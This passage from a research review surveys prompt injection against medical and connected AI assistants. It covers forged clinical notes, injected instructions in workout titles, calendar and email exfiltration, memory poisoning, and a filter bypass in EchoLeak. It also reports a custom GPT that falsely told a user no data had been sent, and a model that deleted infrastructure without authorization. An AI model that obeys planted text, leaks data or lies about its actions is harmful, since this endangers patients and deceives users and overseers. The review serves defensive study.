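| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 54.0% | 14.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 65.0% | 13.9% | 94.1% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 59.4% | 23.2% | 80.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 65.1% | 43.3% | 77.3% |
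| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 65.1% | 38.0% | 80.9% |

Medical ability did not protect the models. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score on the plain questions but was one of the easiest to mislead. MedGemma, which Google trained further on medical data, did no better than the general open models. The effect of more reasoning varied by model. It lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1% but raised it against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%.

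Success depended heavily on the apparent source of the injected sentence. On average, sentences framed as a patient's belief succeeded 18.5% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those framed as a guideline, discharge note or hospital protocol. Bare statements with no source succeeded 65.2% of the time. In a connected record, this would make a forged discharge note much more dangerous than a false claim in a questionnaire answer. However, the models could judge the source only from the sentence's wording, and an attacker can label any text as a discharge note.

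Success also depended on the content of the injected sentence. The most effective sentences invented an exception to a treatment rule, such as a contraindication that doesn't exist (64.1% success), or changed a numerical threshold (60.9%). Sentences that only drew attention to an irrelevant detail succeeded 20.9% of the time. Besides distracting the model, a false rule changes how it interprets facts that are otherwise correct.

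Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which the model saw a true statement supporting the correct option alongside false ones for all the others. The attack success rate fell to 18.7%, and average accuracy nearly returned to normal. A real record also contains plenty of true information, but the benefit would probably be smaller because a record rarely includes a sentence that directly supports the right answer.

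A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and researchers reviewed 89 of the attacked answers, all from GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 34 of them (38.2%), the model gave a wrong answer that relied on the false sentence and could have caused serious harm. This percentage can't be applied to all attacks, because 75 of the 89 answers were wrong, a higher proportion than these models produced overall. The panel also found that the original answer clearly remained the best one in only 84% of the questions after the false sentence was added, so a model that changed its answer may have been justified in some of the rest.

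### Teams of models that read the same record

Some medical AI systems have several models discuss a case before they answer, in the hope that one will catch another's mistake. *The Model Knows Better* tests whether this stops injected text from changing the advice.

The experiment used 591 questions from the US medical licensing exam, with the patient description in each serving as the record. The researchers added one passage to the end of each record in favor of a wrong option chosen at random. They tried eight passages, two written as orders to the model and six written to persuade it.

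They tested two existing systems. MDAgents rates how complex a case is and gives it either to a single clinician agent or to a team. In MedAgents, a group of specialist agents analyzes each case, votes and revises until its members agree. The underlying model was Qwen3.8-27B or Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows how often an answer that was correct without the attack changed to the attacker's option, with no defense in place:

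| System | Direct order | Fabricated study | Expert-consensus note | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen alone | 79.5% | 19.6% | 36.9% | 28.7% |
| MDAgents with Qwen | 57.6% | 23.7% | 38.3% | 26.8% |
| MedAgents with Qwen | 51.7% | 15.0% | 27.7% | 21.7% |
| Llama alone | 99.6% | 60.0% | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| MDAgents with Llama | 99.8% | 74.6% | 53.4% | 60.9% |

MedAgents offered a modest benefit. MDAgents made little difference with Qwen and did worse than the single model with Llama. When the researchers built the two systems on MedGemma and ran 100 of the questions, the attacks succeeded 53.7% of the time against MDAgents and 44.9% against MedAgents.

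Success rates varied widely between passages, which the averages don't show. The second order, which asked the model to play a character who ignores medical evidence, worked in 4% of cases on Qwen alone and 98% on Llama alone. A single success rate for "prompt injection" therefore depends a lot on which passages the testers included.

Collaboration helps so little because voting relies on agents making different errors. If five agents each independently have a 20% chance of answering wrongly, a majority will be wrong only about 6% of the time. If all five read a passage that raises each one's chance of error to 60%, a majority will be wrong about 68% of the time, which is worse than relying on a single agent. Real agents talk to each other and often run on the same model, so their errors are even less independent than in this example.

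In MDAgents with Llama, most agents in a team agreed on a wrong answer for about a fifth of the records when there was no attack. With an injected passage, this happened for almost two thirds of the records, and the wrong answer was nearly always the one the attacker wanted. Much of the earlier research on multi-agent systems studied attacks that start with one compromised agent, where the others still have clean information and can object. When the injected text is in the patient's record, all the agents work from the altered record.

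Clusmann and colleagues had found a similar result with images. They gave a second copy of the model the same image and the first copy's answer, and told it to look for malicious content. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core.

### Why a false consensus note works without an order

The expert-consensus note in the table states that a team of specialists has reviewed the case and recommends a particular option, which is wrong. It changed the answer in 38.3% of cases for MDAgents with Qwen and 53.4% with Llama. This is a persuading injection, so it contains a claim attributed to colleagues rather than a command, and the model has to assess whether the claim is credible.

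Believing the colleague is usually the right policy, and the false note exploits that habit. Notes written in the same way but supporting the correct option raised the accuracy of MDAgents from 89% to 98% with Qwen and from 81% to 96% with Llama.

The note also takes very little skill to write. The attacker needs to know which conclusion to promote, but not the patient's symptoms or test results, because the note gives no reasoning that could conflict with them.

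Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can adapt the injected text. In a further test on 100 questions, another model rewrote the passage after each failure, up to five times. The starting passage presented the wrong answer as the logical conclusion. The attack succeeded at least once in 54% of cases against Qwen alone and 64% against MDAgents with Qwen, compared with about 38% against each when the main experiment used the same passage without rewriting.

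### Models reject the text when asked to check it

In *The Model Knows Better*, the researchers took the injected passage from each record in which the attack had worked and asked the same model only whether the patient's findings (the reported symptoms, examination and test results) supported it. Qwen and Llama each rejected the passage in 84% to 89% of these cases, even though they had just followed it.

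So the models mostly had the knowledge they needed, and differences between the two tasks may have kept them from applying it. When a model answers the patient's question, the injected passage is part of the evidence, and the model can use it to interpret everything else. In the separate check, the model compares the passage with the findings alone, so the passage can't count as evidence for its own claim. The prompt also tells the model to disregard who supposedly made the claim. The researchers built a defense on this difference.

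The 84% to 89% range probably makes the models look somewhat better than they are. In the cases counted as successful attacks, the model could already get the right answer without the injected text. Exam questions also include all the findings needed to answer them, whereas a patient's record may lack the one test result that would expose a false note, so even a careful check might miss it.

The wording of the check also matters. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from manipulated ones, its accuracy was below 1%. GPT-4 was judging finished answers with plausible justifications, and it had no specific claim to test against a patient's findings. A model that can reject a false statement when someone points to it may still be poor at noticing a problem no one has pointed out.

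### From exam questions to a connected record

Most of this evidence comes from exam questions, which are short, include the relevant facts and have one correct answer. A connected record may contain hundreds of notes that repeat and contradict each other, and the patient may ask an open question, such as whether she should be worried. The effect of a record's length is hard to predict. Additional genuine notes could outweigh a planted one, but a long record also gives a model more chances to overlook the fact that contradicts the planted note.

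*AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) describes a design that could be adapted to test injections, although it involves no attacker. The researchers take all the notes from a hospital stay and add a tentative diagnosis that appears nowhere else in the record. A model summarizes the stay, and they compare its summary with one from a matched record in which the same passage is reworded but no diagnosis is added. Replacing the tentative diagnosis with a hostile passage would measure the effect of an injection that works by persuasion in a record of realistic length.

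Most of the experiments also show the model everything at once. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026) uses a sequence more like a real conversation in which a patient uploads another letter halfway through. A model first answers a yes-or-no question about a medical image, then sees a fabricated prescription or clinical note. In one version, the prompt states beforehand that such documents are synthetic.

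All of these tests start with the injected text already in the model's input. A success rate of 40% therefore means that the advice changes 40% of the time once the model has read the text. Before that, the attacker has to get the text into the record and the assistant has to retrieve it, and tests based on exam questions can't measure how often either happens. If the assistant retrieved a planted note for one relevant question in ten, the same 40% would mean changed advice for about 4% of those questions.

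Tools could also reduce the risk. When Zhou and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a web search tool on the hardest set of questions, the attack success rate fell from 81.5% to 16.1%. Consumer assistants can often search the web, so tests without search may overstate the danger to their users. But the model had answered only about 30 of these questions correctly before the attack, and the rate for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was still 40.7% with search. A model can use search to refute a false medical rule more easily than a false statement about what a patient's specialists concluded, because the web has no information about the patient.

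The models keep changing. GPT-5.4 and the other commercial models in *MedMisBench* date from early 2026 and already have successors, while the October 2026 experiments on teams of models used open models that are not at the frontier. We can't tell how much of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement over GPT-5 is real, because the two were tested differently. GPT-5.4's 36% comes from thousands of exam questions with a false sentence beside them, while GPT-5's five failures in five runs a few months earlier came from a single scenario with hidden instructions in the user's own message.

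## Experiments on whether injected text makes an assistant disclose data or act

The experiments on advice provide little evidence on whether injected text can make an assistant disclose data or act. In *AskWearables* (November 2026), Kodathala and colleagues tested disclosure using the kind of data a fitness watch collects. Most of the other evidence comes from agents that handle banking, email or code.

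### Three ways to reach the same data

Kodathala and colleagues generated ten synthetic people, each with 45 days of steps, sleep, heart rate and workouts. They kept the models and tasks the same and varied only how a model reached the data:

- **Whole export.** The researchers put all 45 days into the system prompt, the part of the input that normally holds the developer's instructions.
- **Open tools.** The model could call three unrestricted tools, which returned the person's devices, daily values for any measurement and period, and workouts with their titles and notes.
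- **Broker.** The model could only send a question to separate software, which computed a limited answer within permissions set beforehand.

They tested six open models and three frontier models: Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each person's data also included one body-weight reading that no task required, so seeing it in a reply would be a clear sign of a leak.

### A workout title that gives an order

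In the injection test, the model plays a running-coach assistant, and the user asks for a summary of her training to give to her coach. One of her workout titles contains an instruction to add her weight and resting heart rate. The researchers counted a leak if either figure appeared in the reply.

With the whole export, 54 of 75 runs leaked. With open tools and with the broker, none of the 75 did.

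The study included three other privacy scenarios, none of which had injected text in the data. In one, the user wants a message asking her manager to move a meeting, with her sleep as the explanation, and the message should not reveal her sleep figures. In another, the user's own message tells a scheduling assistant to ignore its instructions and hand over weight and heart-rate data. In the last, the user asks a sleep-coaching assistant for measurements outside its role. The table shows leaks out of 75 runs:

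| Scenario | Whole export | Open tools | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected workout title | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| Message to a manager | 31 | 26 | 1 |
| User overrides the instructions | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Request outside the assistant's role | 61 | 39 | 0 |

The scenario with the most leaks had no attacker and is the least worrying. The user was asking for her own data, so a "leak" there means only that the assistant went beyond its assigned role. The injected title is more worrying because it led the assistant to add unrequested information to a text meant for someone else.

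Even so, the harm in this test is limited. The assistant had no tool for sending anything, so the user could have read the summary before her coach did. The test shows that injected text can change a reply, but not that it can make an assistant send data to an attacker.

### Why open tools may have leaked nothing

The zero for open tools is surprising, since the model could fetch both the title and the figures. At least three explanations are possible, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

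The title's position in the input may have affected the results. In the whole-export condition, the title was in the system prompt. In the open-tools condition, it could reach the model only in a tool result, which models normally give less weight. Real connectors that return an export as a tool result might therefore leak less than the whole-export condition did.

Obeying the title also took more work with open tools, because the model had to request weight and heart-rate measurements that a training summary didn't need. The whole export already included those figures, so the model only had to copy them.

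If a model never requested the list of workouts, it never received the title containing the injected instruction. The run would count as safe even if the model would have followed that instruction.

In the other scenarios, when the user asked for data outside the assistant's role, models with open tools fetched and disclosed it in 39 of 75 runs. This is a reason not to conclude that open tools protect privacy.

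### What the broker's result shows

Under the permissions in this scenario, the broker withheld workout titles, weight and resting heart rate. The models therefore received neither the injected instruction nor the figures it was meant to extract, and could have leaked a figure only by inventing one. The absence of leaks with the broker doesn't show that the models resisted the injected text.

The broker's one leak came in the manager scenario, where the open model gpt-oss-20b invented a number. It wrote that the user had slept "about 5 hours", although the broker had given it no sleep figure. The broker's results therefore show that its limits held in these runs, but not how the models would have behaved if the title had reached them.

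The researchers also built the broker and chose the permissions, scenarios and scoring rules. They reduced the risk of bias by freezing all of these before the main runs and publishing the code and run records, but the scenarios still favor a design that withholds the figures the test checks for.

The count of 54 may also be slightly off. During development, an early version of the leak detector flagged 16 replies in the injection scenario, 7 of them wrongly. In one type of error, it read a sleep time of 6 hours 54 minutes as a heart rate of 54. The researchers corrected the detector before the main runs but didn't check the new version against a fresh set of hand-labeled replies.

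### Five runs per frontier model

Almost all the leaks came from the open models. With the whole export, the three frontier models together leaked once in 60 runs across the four scenarios, so at least 53 of the 54 leaks caused by the workout title came from the open models. Those models had 60 runs in that test and leaked in at least 88% of them.

Given the whole export, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answered 92% of the study's accuracy questions correctly but still leaked data in 37 of its 40 privacy runs.

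The frontier results are encouraging:

| Model | Whole export | Open tools | Broker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Only five of each set of 20 runs involved the injected title. A model that followed the title 10% of the time would still produce no leaks in five runs 59% of the time. Five runs without a leak are compatible with a true leak rate as high as about 52%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 370 runs without a leak.

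Even 370 runs would establish the rate only for this title, and success varied widely between passages in the experiments on advice. Nobody rewrote the title after a failure, which an adaptive attacker would do.

### Personal data in a banking agent

Security researchers have tested tool-using agents more extensively outside health. AgentDojo, a common benchmark introduced in 2024, has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases. Its agents work in four simulated settings, none of which involves health records: an office workspace with email and calendars, the messaging service Slack, a bank and a travel service.

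Each security case pairs a user's task, such as adding a calendar event, with an attacker's goal, such as stealing credit card details. The benchmark places injected text in data that the agent will read while doing the user's task. It measures whether the agent completes that task and whether it achieves the attacker's goal.

Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, adapted AgentDojo's banking setting to test whether injected text could make an agent disclose anything it had seen while doing the user's task. AgentDojo's own disclosure cases involve only data in a source the attacker controls, such as a security code in an email. A connected health assistant faces the risk tested by Alizadeh and colleagues if it reads a lab history and then comes across a planted instruction.

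The injected text told the agent to email personal details to an outside address. Across 16 banking tasks, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most of the six models and 40% of the time against Llama 4. Most models' completion rates for the users' tasks also fell by 15 to 50 percentage points under attack, so an attack can disrupt the user's task even if it fails to extract data.

Success depended heavily on what the attacker asked for. Injected requests for only a password failed against every model except Llama 4. Requests for details such as an account balance and address succeeded 93% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models sometimes disclosed the less sensitive details while refusing to give the password in the same request. Some models were more likely to disclose the password when the request also included two other details.

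It isn't yet clear whether models would protect a diagnosis, as they do a password, or disclose it, as they do an address. The medical agents on the DTap platform firmly refused explicit requests for personal information, but the open models in *AskWearables* readily disclosed weight and heart rate. A model may not treat a resting heart rate as sensitive.

Alizadeh and colleagues also ran a larger set of 48 tasks, where attacks succeeded about 15% of the time on average. Attacks succeeded most often when the user wanted the agent to extract data or authorize something, because these tasks resemble what the attacker wants. This suggests that health assistants are at higher risk, since they mostly retrieve and summarize personal data.

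This study tested models that are now old, and it assumed that the attacker knows how the system retrieves its data, which makes attacks easier. Its percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for current assistants. The finding that an agent can protect one kind of personal data while disclosing another is more likely to remain useful.

### One attempt or many

The main evidence on newer models comes from system cards, in which developers describe a model's pre-release safety tests. Some cards report how often an attack works within a given number of attempts, which is more informative than a single success rate.

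VentureBeat drew on Anthropic's February 2026 system card for results on Claude Opus 4.6. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an unofficial summary of a later card, gives results for Claude Mythos Preview on a benchmark from the security startup Gray Swan, which worked with the UK AI Security Institute:

| Model and setting | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 0% | 0% across 200 |
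| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | – | 57.1% within 200 |
| Mythos Preview, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.1% | Near zero within 100 |

The same model was completely resistant in one setting and easy to attack in another, so a developer's claim that a model resists prompt injection means little unless it specifies the setting.

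The results for the graphical interface also don't fit the simple calculation for independent attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 12 attempts about 90% of the time, and almost certainly within 200. The measured rate was 78.6%. The attempts were evidently not independent, probably because some attack goals were easy and others failed however often the testers tried. An average success rate can hide a few weaknesses that an attacker could exploit repeatedly.

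An assistant may reread a passage planted in a health record each time the user asks a question that retrieves it, so one passage could give the attacker several attempts. This wouldn't be an adaptive attack, since the wording stays the same, but even a low success rate per reading could add up for someone who uses the assistant every day.

Newer models appear much harder to attack. On the Gray Swan benchmark, single attack attempts succeeded about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6, compared with 0.1% against Mythos Preview. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. These improvements are too large to dismiss as noise, and they are consistent with the low leak rates of frontier models in *AskWearables*.

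In tests reported in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through chat but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The security vendor NeuralTrust gives scores from the same card for the largest of the three models, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol scored 1.000 for robustness on connectors and 0.910 on function calling, in which the model calls tools that a developer has defined.

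The connector score is more relevant to a person who links health data to ChatGPT. A perfect score is reassuring, but it covers only the attacks OpenAI tried. The function-calling score matters more for companies that build their own health assistants on OpenAI's models. OpenAI describes the later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

NeuralTrust also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorized actions with no attacker involved, including deleting infrastructure, more often than GPT-5.5 did. Tests of injected text therefore need a comparison with clean data, as in the experiments on advice. Otherwise researchers may blame an attack for something the model would have done anyway.

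There is no matching system-card figure for Google in this comparison. Gemini 4 Neon did not leak data in 60 runs in *AskWearables*, which is useful evidence, but only 15 of those runs used the injection scenario, and the broker withheld the title in five of those 15.

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied indirect prompt injection more generally, through a large public competition outside the companies' own tests. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Its examples of outside data are emails, documents and code repositories. Health records also contain documents, but unlike a stranger's email, a clinical note carries authority in medical decisions.

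### A medical agent that writes reports

In *Why Trust Your Agent?*, Kearns (2026) tested injected text in a medical application whose agents could use tools. The application reads the details of a hospital visit and writes a PDF report. For patients with suspected Covid-19, it also searches for similar X-rays. All the patient records were synthetic.

Kearns placed injected text in two kinds of data: free-text fields about the visit and descriptions attached to the X-rays that the search returned. Five small, inexpensive models each faced 40 scenarios, once per scenario. In the original version of the application, which gave one agent access to all the tools, the results were:

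| Attacker's goal | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Change the Covid-19 finding | 47 of 80 (59%) |
| Replace the report's content | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Cause an unintended tool call | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Disclose data or hidden instructions | 9 of 70 (13%) |

Seven of the nine disclosures exposed patient records. One disclosure scenario used text in an X-ray's description to try to send patient data out through an image address in the report, but the attack failed against all five models.

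Changing the report's content was much easier than making the agent disclose data or misuse a tool. This makes sense because the agent's job was already to write a medical conclusion, so the injected text only had to supply a different one. Disclosing records or calling a tool without reason required the agent to do something that looked unrelated to its task.

When Kearns redesigned the application to restrict each agent's tools and data, no unintended tool call succeeded. But in six of the seven cases that the redesign fixed, the model still issued the call and the software blocked it. Counting only completed actions would therefore have made the models seem harder to manipulate than they were.

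The figures are rough because Kearns scored the attacks alone, grouped them by goal after seeing the results, and ran each scenario only once per model. The differences between goals therefore need confirmation, and larger models might do better. Still, the study combines clinical text, tools and disclosure in one experiment, unlike *AskWearables* and the banking tests.

### The missing test on FHIR records

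Searches of the preprint server arXiv found no test that places injected text in a FHIR record read by an agent that can write orders or send messages. The searches could have missed a study in a medical journal or an unpublished test by a hospital or vendor. Kearns's application didn't use FHIR and produced reports, not orders. *MPIB*, the medical injection benchmark from Lee and colleagues, scores how harmful a model's advice is.

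Researchers have built realistic FHIR environments, but they use them to measure competence. MedAgentBench, for example, has 300 tasks written by physicians, a FHIR server and 100 de-identified patient profiles. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports that an agent in MedAgentBench has up to eight rounds to find information or submit a clinical order. The server acknowledges orders without saving them, so researchers can examine what an agent tried to do without changing the record.

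According to *Medmarks* (2026), a task counts as successful if the agent makes the correct requests and produces the required information or order. The first models tested completed between 4% and 70% of the tasks. *Cura 1T* (2026) reports 94.0% for its healthcare model and 93.7% for the best frontier model in its comparison.

These scores don't measure resistance to injected text, because the record contains nothing meant to mislead the agent. Greater competence could even increase the danger. The main weakness of Cura 1T's base model was that it often chose the right clinical action but submitted an order the server rejected, for instance because a required field was missing. An agent that makes such mistakes will also fail to carry out some harmful instructions, and it loses this accidental protection as it learns to write valid orders.

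PhysicianBench comes closer to the missing test because its agents read notes by many authors and can write orders and message patients. But Liu and colleagues tested whether the agents complete a doctor's work correctly, so a high score wouldn't show that an agent would ignore a hostile note.

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* describes a "fault-injection" study in which researchers altered the requests an agent had made and checked whether another model noticed the problem. This could show whether a reviewer would catch a dangerous order before it took effect, but not how often text in a patient's record would cause an agent to write one.

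## Vulnerabilities reported in deployed assistants

Security researchers have used injected text to steal data from several commercial assistants, usually through email, calendars or shared documents. They have also manipulated two health products, but in both cases they typed the text into the product directly. Searches found no publicly disclosed attack through an imported medical record.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

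Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's emails and files. In January 2025, the research group Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could make Copilot disclose this material by sending a single email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context and required no particular action by the user. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published the flaw, which it called EchoLeak, on 11 June.

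Copilot already had protections against this kind of attack, but *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes how the attack got past several of them in turn, including a classifier Microsoft had built to detect prompt injection.

Microsoft rated the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database, lists both scores. The scores differ because Microsoft judged that the flaw could affect systems beyond Copilot and allow small changes to data. Both organizations assumed that an attacker needed no login or help from the user.

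Nobody is known to have been harmed. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed user data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to check for misuse, though it also has an interest in finding none. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "Exploitation: none" in the vulnerability record three days after publication, so the entry reflects only what people knew then.

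A month later, Armitage (2025), a British GP, argued in *Prompt injection attacks* that healthcare agents have the same weakness. Armitage reasoned by analogy and did not test a medical system.

### Calendar invitations and ChatGPT

In September 2025, the security company EdisonWatch showed that a calendar invitation could make ChatGPT send a user's private emails to an attacker. The attacker needed only the victim's email address. SecurityWeek's *ChatGPT’s Calendar Integration Can Be Exploited to Steal Emails* reports that the attack worked when the victim asked ChatGPT for help preparing for the day, even if they hadn't accepted the invitation.

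This case is the closest parallel to a connected health record. The user asks an ordinary question, the assistant reads a short text field that someone else filled in, and the data leaves through a different connector from the one that supplied the text. A portal message could reach a health assistant in a similar way.

The demonstration used a feature available only in ChatGPT's developer mode, and the user had to approve each action. EdisonWatch's founder, Eito Miyamura, argued that people would tire of these requests and approve them without thinking. This is plausible, but the demonstration didn't measure it. EdisonWatch didn't report the attack to OpenAI because the weakness was already known and affected other assistants. SecurityWeek describes no real victims.

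A month earlier, the security company SafeBreach had used calendar invitations to attack Google's Gemini. Its researchers could steal emails, delete calendar events, locate the victim and control home appliances.

Other researchers attacked ChatGPT through documents and email. OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) describes a demonstration in which one document exposed data in linked services such as Google Drive. The security company Radware found that an email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research tool leak the contents of a Gmail inbox. Radware reported the flaw, called ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025).

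### Attacks that start with a link

Several later attacks required the victim to click a link. The security company Varonis found a flaw in Copilot Personal, Microsoft's free consumer assistant, and named it CoSnitch. Kantra (2026) reports that one click could give an attacker data from connected Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook and OneDrive accounts. The link itself carried the attacker's text, so this attack is less like one through a health record.

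One version of CoSnitch did use outside data. The researchers asked Copilot to summarize a web page they had prepared, and Copilot produced a normal summary but also saved the attacker's instructions to its lasting memory. Expert Insights' *Microsoft Copilot Flaw Chain Lets Hackers Steal Data* reports that the instructions still worked in later sessions and that nobody appears to have used the flaw in a real attack.

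The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) classifies CoSnitch as an "incident" rather than a hazard, partly because researchers had demonstrated it. Incident counts from such databases therefore include some attacks that only researchers carried out.

Varonis had already disclosed a similar one-click flaw in Copilot Personal, called Reprompt, which Microsoft fixed in January 2026. In June, Varonis disclosed another, SearchLeak, which worked against Copilot's business search despite that product's extra safeguards, according to The Next Web. Microsoft has fixed individual flaws, but researchers have kept finding new ways to achieve the same result.

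*Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) describes three flaws in Anthropic's Claude.ai that together let an attacker deliver injected text and extract sensitive information. The attack didn't use Claude's health connectors. Anthropic had fixed one flaw by the time the security company Oasis disclosed all three in March 2026 and was working on the other two, according to TechRadar's *Three high-risk AI vulnerabilities discovered in Claude.ai*.

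### Doctronic's medical chatbot

Doctronic is a New York startup that runs a telehealth clinic in all 50 US states and a public medical chatbot. In December 2025, Utah began a pilot in which patients with chronic conditions can renew certain prescriptions through Doctronic's AI without a doctor's direct approval. The following month, the security company Mindgard tested the public chatbot. Mindgard sells tools for finding vulnerabilities in AI systems (MedCity News, 2026).

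Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)* describes how the Doctronic chatbot accepted fabricated official announcements as true. The chatbot repeated a vaccine conspiracy theory, recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal and tripled the standard dose of the opioid OxyContin. It also revealed about 60 pages of its internal instructions.

The tester typed all the attack text directly into the chat. Models normally give less weight to imported records than to a user's own messages, so this case is weaker evidence about attacks through records. It still shows that this chatbot would accept an invented medical authority without checking that it existed.

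Mindgard reported the problems on 23 January. A Doctronic employee passed the report to an internal team, but two days later Mindgard received an automated message that the request was closed. Mindgard replied that the problems remained, and Doctronic's system closed the request again. When Mindgard published its findings in March, its researchers said the flaws were still there.

Doctronic's co-founder, Matt Pavelle, said a licensed physician reviews prescriptions nationwide before they are authorized, and the Utah program has its own eligibility rules and checks. He said Doctronic excludes controlled drugs such as OxyContin from all its programs, whatever a conversation or note contains. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026) also notes that Mindgard tested the public chatbot, not the Utah tool.

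Mindgard used its own accounts, requested no prescriptions and didn't interfere with real consultations. There is therefore no known harm, but also no evidence on whether Doctronic's other checks would have stopped an unsafe prescription.

### Why Doctronic's referral notes matter

When a patient asks to see one of Doctronic's doctors, the chatbot writes a summary of the case for the doctor to read beforehand. The summary uses the SOAP format (subjective, objective, assessment, plan), a standard structure for clinical notes. In Mindgard's test, the summary recommended the tripled OxyContin dose.

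Most of the manipulation ended with the chat session, but Doctronic saved the note and added it as medical history to the model's instructions in the patient's later chats. Mindgard found that the false dose carried over into a new chat without another attack.

The doctor and the model in the later chat both receive the note without the conversation that produced it. A doctor might be suspicious of a patient who asked for three times the normal dose, but in the note that dose looks like the system's own recommendation.

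A direct attack can therefore produce a persuading injection that later affects someone else. If a clinic added such a note to a patient's record, neither accurate provenance information nor HL7's AIAST tag would show that a user had misled the AI. A connected health assistant might then treat the note as a professional opinion, the kind of source that misled models most often in *MedMisBench*.

In Mindgard's test, the altered note stayed within Doctronic, and no other assistant read it. Mindgard didn't test whether a doctor would notice the dose. The Doctronic case shows that a chatbot can turn a user's false statement into a lasting clinical document, but not how often such documents would enter medical records or mislead their readers.

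### Heidi Health's scribe

Heidi Health makes an AI scribe, which writes clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. More than 1,250 clinicians in New Zealand's emergency departments have access to it. Its instructions forbid it to suggest diagnoses or treatments.

Mindgard's *How We Jailbroke Heidi Health to Abandon Its Rules* reports that in February 2026 a tester got around this restriction and obtained a diagnosis for an invented patient. The scribe also explained how a doctor might steal a patient's identity and gave advice on poisoning people. As with Doctronic, the tester typed the text directly, so the test provides little evidence about attacks through outside data.

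Heidi first replied that it didn't engage with unsolicited vulnerability reports, but its security team asked for details the same day. After receiving them on 23 February, the team said that new safeguards already blocked the attack and gave Mindgard access to a test system. Mindgard confirmed on 1 March that the problems were fixed. That month, Heidi Health (2026) published version 1.0 of a disclosure policy in which it welcomes such reports.

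The company disputed that Mindgard had found a vulnerability in its product. Its head of security, Seb Welsh, said a user would have to deliberately manipulate their own session and then choose to act on the answer, which is possible with any general-purpose AI. Health New Zealand said the test had not put patient information at risk or connected to its systems. Green also cites, in *AI scribe concerns highlighted after 'jailbreak' exercise*, Australian media reports that the country's medicines regulator was reviewing the product.

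Welsh is right that the test revealed no way for an outsider to harm a patient, but the test doesn't show that the scribe is safe from outside text. According to the instructions Mindgard published, the model also receives the consultation transcript and may receive earlier clinical documents. Mindgard didn't test either as a source of injected text.

### A "personal doctor" that leaked a patient's assessment

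In a demonstration, researchers at the security company Check Point built a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with instructions chosen by its maker, to act as a personal doctor. A test user uploaded lab results and described symptoms. The GPT gave an apparently normal assessment while sending the patient's name and the assessment to the researchers' server.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) reports that the user saw no warning or request for approval when data leaked from ChatGPT. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. OpenAI had already identified the underlying problem itself and finished fixing it on 20 February 2026. Check Point describes no real victims.

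The demonstration shows that users can't rely on an assistant's account of where their data went. The attacker didn't need the whole file, since the model's assessment gave the sensitive information in a convenient form. The malicious instructions came from the GPT's maker, so the demonstration doesn't show that text in a lab report could have had the same effect.

### Real attempts to influence assistants

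Most of these cases are demonstrations, but Microsoft found evidence of real attempts to influence assistants. Over 60 days, its researchers found 50 different prompts in links from 31 companies, some of them in health. The prompts were written to make assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it in future conversations.

These companies were legitimate businesses promoting themselves, which suggests that a health assistant could attract marketers as well as criminals. However, the text arrived through links, not medical records. Microsoft counted attempts to change an assistant's memory, whether or not they succeeded, and found that their effectiveness varied between assistants.

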